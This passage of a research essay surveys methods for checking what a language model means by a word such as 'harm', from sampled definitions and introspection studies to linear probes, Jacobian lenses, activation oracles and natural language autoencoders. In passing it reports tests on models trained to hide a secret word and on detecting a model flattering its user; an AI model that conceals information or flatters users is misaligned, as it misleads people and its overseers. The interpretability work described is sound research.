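Sampling can also miss a real signal. *Latent Introspection* (2026) reports that a 32-billion-parameter model answered yes with a probability of 0.3% when a concept had been injected and 0.2% when it hadn't. A hundred samples would almost certainly show no difference. With a more informative prompt, the probability of yes after an injection rose to 39.2%.

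The experiment closest to asking for definitions was about grammar. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, gave 21 open models pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not. They asked each model which sentence was better, and separately measured which sentence the model itself gave the higher probability:

$$\Delta = \ln P(S_1) - \ln P(S_2)$$

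Both methods were usually right about the grammar, but they agreed with each other only weakly, at about 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A model's answers also predicted its own probabilities no better than they predicted those of a very similar model, such as one that differed only in its random starting numbers. The models were answering from general knowledge of English, which similar models shared. If definitions work like this, we can learn little about a model's concept of "harm" from its own account that we couldn't learn from another model's.

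Other results are mixed. According to Song and colleagues, Binder and others found that models trained to predict their own answers to hypothetical questions predicted those answers better than other models trained on the same facts. But *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) describes an experiment in which models' reports of their own sampling temperature followed the style of the text they had just written, and another model could infer the temperature from that text equally well. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that models can have special access to their own states on some tasks under favourable conditions, but not reliably.

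### Ninety definitions of "harm"

Suppose 90 of the 100 samples define harm as physical or psychological injury to a person, and the other 10 add damage to property or interests. All 100 came from new conversations with a post-trained model that had no system prompt.

A supporter of the role-play account would conclude that the assistant character has a regular way of defining harm, and that the parameters encode it. The prober could test this by changing the character, taking 100 samples with each of three system prompts, for an insurance lawyer, an ecologist and a parent. If the injury definition fell to 20% for the lawyer and 10% for the ecologist, that would suggest it belongs to the assistant character. If it stayed near 90% for all three, there would be less reason to attribute it to the character.

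Someone who takes belief to be a stable disposition would find 90 definitions promising but would also want to see how the model uses the word. The prober could describe twenty events, such as a broken arm, a humiliating insult, stolen savings and a poisoned river that nobody uses, and ask in separate conversations whether each is harm. The prober could also ask the model to moderate comments or advise a company that has promised to do no harm. If the model counts stolen savings as harm 48 times out of 50, it doesn't believe* that harm is only injury to a person, however often it gives that definition. It may still believe* that people usually define the word that way.

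Under Herrmann and Levinstein's standards, the samples alone support no conclusion about belief. A researcher would need an open model to apply those standards. To test the claim about English, the researcher would check whether the model's general representation of truth marks "harm means injury to a person" as true and its negation as false. To test the concept the model uses when it judges cases, the researcher could train a probe on broken arms and burns, try it on damage to savings and rivers, and then alter the pattern it finds. If weakening the pattern makes the model stop calling theft harm, while its definition stays the same, the model was using a concept that its definition didn't describe.

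## How sampled definitions compare with other methods

A hundred sampled definitions of "harm" don't show how probable a definition the model didn't write was, or what happened inside the model when it last used the word in a sentence. Other methods can help with both, but many need more access to the model than a commercial chatbot gives.

### Scoring candidate definitions

With an open-weight model, the prober can write candidate definitions and compute the probability of each one following a definition prompt. This works even for a definition that would turn up once in a million samples, and the result has no sampling error.

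The score depends on wording as well as meaning, so the prober should compare it with the score for an empty string, as with ghost tokens. Suppose "a large bird" has a probability of 0.01 for "crane" and 0.005 for the empty string, while "a tall wading bird with a long neck" has probabilities of 0.0002 and 0.000001. The second definition is much more specific to "crane", even though the first scores 50 times higher, because the word makes the second 200 times as probable and the first only twice as probable.

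Someone who can't see a model's probabilities can still ask it which of two definitions is better, but *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (Hu and Levy, 2023) showed that asking a model and measuring its probabilities give different results. For example, to test how a model continues "The keys to the cabinet", a researcher can compare the probabilities of "is" and "are" as the next word, or quote the words to the model and ask which word is most likely to come next. The two methods would agree if the model could report its own probabilities perfectly.

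Hu and Levy compared the direct method, which reads a model's probabilities, with three kinds of question on six models from the Flan-T5 and GPT-3 families. The tasks ranged from predicting the last word of a sentence to choosing the more grammatical of two sentences. The direct method nearly always did at least as well as the questions, and their results agreed less as the questions moved further from plain word prediction. So a model can fail a question about language even when its probabilities are right. One exception was a small test in Chinese, where GPT-3.5 picked the right sentence 60% of the time by probability and 80% when asked a question.

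For larger models, asking questions can be more accurate than comparing probabilities. When Song and colleagues tested grammar, probabilities were more accurate than questions for models with fewer than 70 billion parameters, but less accurate for larger ones. Pasternak (2026), in *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models*, found an even wider gap in a test of emphasis. If Mary gave one book to her teacher and one to a friend, "Mary only gave her teacher a BOOK" is true, but "Mary only gave her TEACHER a book" is false. When Pasternak compared the probabilities of the sentences in 282 such pairs, all 17 models did better than chance. When asked to choose between the sentences, small models did badly, but the largest Gemma 4 model chose correctly 95.3% of the time with the better of two prompts, far above its score by probability.

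Pasternak's explanation is that models rarely put a word in bold or capitals unprompted, so both sentences are improbable and the difference between them is hard to measure. When random symbols marked the emphasis instead, accuracy fell more for probabilities than for choices. A correct definition could likewise have a low probability just because its wording is unusual, and then asking the model to choose between two definitions would be the fairer test. Pasternak recommends using both methods, loosely comparing measuring probabilities to testing how someone speaks, and asking questions to testing what they understand.

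### Guessing a word from its description

In a reverse dictionary test, the model reads a description and has to name the word. The test needs only text replies. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tried it on 15 base models with descriptions of 1,854 objects. Each prompt began with up to 48 examples, written as a description, an arrow and a word. Accuracy levelled off at 12 to 24 examples. On another 200 descriptions, all written by people, Llama 2 13B named the right word 74% of the time, compared with 43% for an older network trained specifically for this task.

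If a word can be guessed from its sampled definition, the definition contains enough information to identify the word, but it may not say what the word means. For example, "the bird in Lufthansa's logo" identifies a crane without defining it. Xu and colleagues found that putting the words of a description in random order reduced performance by only 18%. A few informative words are often enough to identify the word being defined, so a definition that combines them wrongly could pass. A true definition can also fail, since few readers would guess "crane" from "a large bird".

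### Definitions from a word's use in sentences

A model can also define a word as it is used in a particular sentence. In "The crane lifted the last beam", for example, it should define "crane" as the machine. In *Automatically Generated Definitions and their utility for Modeling Word Meaning*, Periti, Alfter and Tahmasebi (2024) trained two Llama models to write such definitions, then converted each definition into a list of numbers. By comparing these lists, a program can estimate whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, group its uses by sense, and detect changes in its meaning over time. On all three tasks, the method outperformed earlier methods that didn't use labelled examples.

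Researchers use a similar approach to describe a model's internal features. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, gave 40 short passages that activated a feature to Llama 3.1 70B and had it write an explanation. A model then used the explanation to tell which other passages activated the feature and which didn't. Explaining a million features this way would cost about $200.

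Explanations based only on the passages with the strongest activations were specific but missed many other cases, while those based on the full range could become too broad to mean much. Definitions of words also depend on the passages chosen. If every sentence containing "crane" is about a building site, the definitions will leave out the bird. A model can also correctly define an invented word from a clear enough sentence, so its definition doesn't show how it would interpret the word elsewhere.

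The best sentences for probing would be ones the model wrote itself. Suppose a model writes a thousand passages on varied topics that contain "harm", and a program defines each use and sorts the uses by meaning. If 40% of the uses are about damage to property or interests, but only 10% of the model's sampled definitions mention such damage, the definitions are a poor guide to how the model uses the word.

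### Linear probes

The remaining methods read the model's internal numbers, which in practice requires an open-weight model or a job at the company that trained it. A linear probe looks for one property at a time:

$$P(\text{property}) = \sigma(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{h} + b)$$

Here $\mathbf{h}$ is the list of internal numbers for one token, $\sigma$ maps the result to a number between 0 and 1, and $\mathbf{w}$ and $b$ are learned from labelled examples.

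Xu and colleagues read the numbers at the arrow, just before the model named the object. They used probes to detect properties that people had listed for each object, such as living under water. Given one object with a property and one without it, the average probe ranked them correctly about 96% of the time. The probes detected encyclopaedic facts about an object more easily than its appearance.

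Probes could check a definition clause by clause. If a model defines a crane as a bird with long legs, one probe can look for "bird" and another for "long legs". But a successful probe shows only that the information is present, and the model may not use it. Probes have done relatively well even when the model only had to repeat the object's name. They also find only what the researcher has thought to label, whereas a hundred sampled definitions can include a sense nobody expected.

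### The logit lens and the Jacobian lens

The logit lens needs no labels. A model's last step turns the final layer's numbers into token scores with a table of weights, $W_U$. The lens applies this step to an earlier layer $\ell$:

$$\text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(\mathbf{h}_\ell)\big)$$

The result shows which tokens the model would favour if the later layers added nothing. *J-Space* (2026) gives an example from Gemma 3 4B, which has 34 layers. The prompt was "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". Through most of the layers, the lens showed ordinary continuations such as "been" and "not". "Spider" appeared only after layer 26, and "eight" at layer 29.

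The method assumes that every layer represents a word the same way the final layer does. According to *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026), it is unreliable in early layers, favours some tokens, and fails entirely on some models, including BLOOM and OPT.

Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) introduces a correction called the Jacobian lens. It multiplies $\mathbf{h}_\ell$ by a matrix $J_\ell$ before the last step:

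$$\text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell\,\mathbf{h}_\ell)\big)$$

The matrix describes how, on average over a thousand texts, a small change at layer $\ell$ affects the final layer at the same token or a later one. On the spider prompt, this lens already showed "spiders" at layer 21.

The researchers then tested whether these readings affect what a model reports. They told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of something, such as a sport, and name it. Before it answered, they swapped the lens direction for its choice, such as soccer, with the direction for another item of the same kind. The new item was then among the five most probable answers in 88% of trials. They also split a fuller representation of each concept into a part that the lens can read and a remainder. Swapping the readable part worked in 59% of trials, compared with only 5% for the remainder, even though the remainder held about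 93% of the variance.

In another experiment described in *J-Space*, Claude read a Spanish passage, and the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" inside the model. When they asked for a famous author who wrote in that language, the answer changed from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But when they asked Claude to continue the passage, it still wrote in Spanish. Claude apparently used different representations to answer questions about the language and to write in it. If the same is true of word meanings, a lens may show the meaning a model is ready to state while a different representation guides how it uses the word.

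Both lenses print single tokens, which can be ambiguous. As *Understanding AI from the Inside* points out, "photo" might stand for photoperiodism or for some other word. The token "crane" is even less help to someone who wants to know how the model defines "crane", and who has to look for accompanying tokens such as "bird" or "steel".

### Models that describe internal numbers

The prober can get a whole phrase by having a model describe an activation (a token's internal numbers at some layer) in words. Patchscopes, a method from 2024, copies the activation into a placeholder in another prompt and lets the model continue the text. Ghost tokens and self-explained features work in much the same way. The model hasn't been trained to read such insertions, so it may give a default answer that has little to do with the activation.

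Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained models to answer questions about activations. An activation oracle starts as a copy of the model it will examine. Its training set had about a million examples, in which it answered questions about hidden instructions, classified texts, and predicted the words before or after an activation. At each placeholder, the program adds the activation $\mathbf{v}$ to the oracle's own numbers $\mathbf{h}$, scaled to the same length:

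$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} + \lVert\mathbf{h}\rVert\,\frac{\mathbf{v}}{\lVert\mathbf{v}\rVert}$$

In one test, the researchers taught models facts about invented people, such as their favourite food. The oracle then received activations from a sentence containing only a person's name. On open-weight models, the untrained method got about 5% of the facts right and the oracle about 14%. The low scores may be partly due to the models being examined, which answered over 80% of open questions about these people but did little better than chance on yes-or-no versions. The facts may therefore have been hard to find in the activations.

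Another test used 20 versions of Gemma 2 9B, each trained to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that read the model's internal numbers. But on one of the three kinds of secret that Karvonen and colleagues tested, a method that used only the model's text did better than the oracle.

Oracles also guess when they can't determine the answer. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, reduced these errors by sampling. On the secret-word task, single answers were right 46.6% of the time. When they sampled ten answers for each case and kept only the cases where at least eight agreed, 94.3% of the remaining cases were right. But only 19.4% of the cases remained, so the filter kept right answers for about 18% of all cases.

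Sampled answers can also miss information in an oracle's probabilities. In a test of whether a model was flattering its user, one oracle was right only half the time because it tended to answer "No". Yet its probability of "Yes" was higher for a flattering case than for an honest one 83% of the time.

Like earlier models trained to read internal numbers, the oracle may identify the word behind the activation and define it from general knowledge. Because the oracle began as a copy of the same model, its answer would resemble another sampled definition, and the prober might mistake it for independent confirmation. The control is again a copy of the model that receives only the text.

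Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoided the need for correct answers in training. One model describes an activation, and a second tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone, rather like a reverse dictionary for internal numbers. If $\hat{\mathbf{h}}$ is the rebuilt activation and $\bar{\mathbf{h}}$ the average one, the score is

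$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\mathbf{h}-\hat{\mathbf{h}}\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\mathbf{h}-\bar{\mathbf{h}}\rVert^2}$$

A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and always guessing the average scores 0. The trained pairs reached 0.6 to 0.8.

The researchers tested the descriptions by editing them. When Claude Opus 4.6 was about to write the second line of a couplet, the description of its activations mentioned a rabbit. They changed the rabbit to a mouse, along with related words, rebuilt activations from both versions of the description, and added the difference to the model's own activations. When the added difference was strong enough, the rhyme changed as intended about half the time.

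Many of the descriptions also contained false details, such as quotations that weren't in the text. Claims about the general theme were right more often than specific ones, and claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. Someone who used the method on "harm" could trust "injury" more than "a broken wrist", especially if "injury" recurred.

### Checking a sampled definition

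Nobody seems to have sampled a model's definition of an ordinary word and then used any of these methods on the same model to check it. The studies of probabilities were about grammar and plausibility, and those of activations were about things like secret words and planned rhymes. The closest precedents are the tests of feature descriptions and the plug-in test for invented words.

Several of these checks would be easy to run on an open-weight model. Scoring would show whether sampling had missed a probable definition, and a reverse dictionary would expose one that is too vague. To find out whether the definition fits the model's own writing, the prober could adapt one of Paulo and colleagues' tests. They measured how much an explanation $z$ helps a model predict a passage $x$, compared with a fixed dummy explanation $\tilde z$:

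$$\ln P(x \mid z) - \ln P(x \mid \tilde z)$$

Here $x$ would be a passage where the model used "harm", with the word replaced by "X" so that the scoring model couldn't rely on what it already associates with the word. The explanation $z$ would be a sampled definition of X. A definition that describes the model's usage should make these passages more probable than a rival definition does. In the original study, this score agreed least with the others, so a prober shouldn't rely on it alone.

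The best evidence would still come from weakening the model's internal pattern for "injury" and checking whether both its definition of "harm" and its judgments of cases change. If only the definition changed, the model would resemble Claude with the Spanish passage.

### All the methods side by side

| Method | Access needed | What it measures | Main source of error | Best check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
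| Repeated definitions | text replies | how often a model gives each sense | style and wording of the prompt | other wordings, then use in tasks |
| Written-out probabilities (verbalized sampling) | text replies | the spread a model states | stated and actual rates differ | counts from real text |
| Definition trees | token probabilities | likely openings | branches cut too early | random samples |
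| Ghost tokens | editing embeddings | the definition of a point | the prompt's default answer | the same prompt with an empty string |
| Invented words | training an embedding | whether a definition has the word's effect | a right score from wrong answers | a second measure of the behaviour |
| Colour chains | text replies | the spread of colours for a word | choices that break the assumed rule | behaviour the chain didn't use |
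| Repeated guessing | text replies | a model's prior | answers that aren't samples | one question asked many times |
| Courts' questions to chatbots | text replies | a model's account of ordinary meaning | wording, and text that discusses words | surveys of speakers |
| Use tests | text replies | how a model applies a concept | hard tasks and doubtful grading | several kinds of task |
| Scoring candidates | token probabilities | how probable a given definition is | unusual wording and length | the score without the word |
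| Reverse dictionary | text replies | whether a description identifies a word | a few telling words are enough | similar words as alternatives |
| Definitions from sentences | text replies and a set of sentences | the sense in each sentence | unrepresentative sentences | new sentences |
| Linear probes | internal numbers and labels | whether information is present | information the model doesn't use | altering the direction |
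| Logit and Jacobian lenses | internal numbers and output weights | words a model is close to producing | ambiguous single tokens | swapping directions |
| Patchscopes | reading and replacing internal numbers | a model's description of an activation | default answers | an unrelated activation |
| Activation oracles | internal numbers and training | answers about an activation | guesses and recovered text | a copy that sees only the text |
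| Natural language autoencoders | internal numbers and extensive training | a description that can rebuild an activation | invented details | editing the description |

### Where the cases agree and differ

In nearly every case where a model has too little information, it gives default answers, such as GPT-J's members of groups or the activation oracle's "No". Any method that produces text therefore needs a control run without the word or activation being studied. In most cases, the main answer was easier to recover than the full spread of answers, as with the colours for "lemon".

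Repeated answers are more reliable in some cases than in others. When eight of ten answers from an oracle agreed, they were nearly always right, probably because its guesses varied. But DeepSeek V4 Flash often repeated the same wrong reading of a specialised term in every further sample.

The methods also differ in what a prober can compare the results with. An invented word has a known effect on the model. For colours and insurance disputes, the prober can use human answers, though these are more useful to a judge than to someone who wants to know what a word means to GPT-4. A random point in GPT-J's embedding space has no known effect or human answers to compare with.
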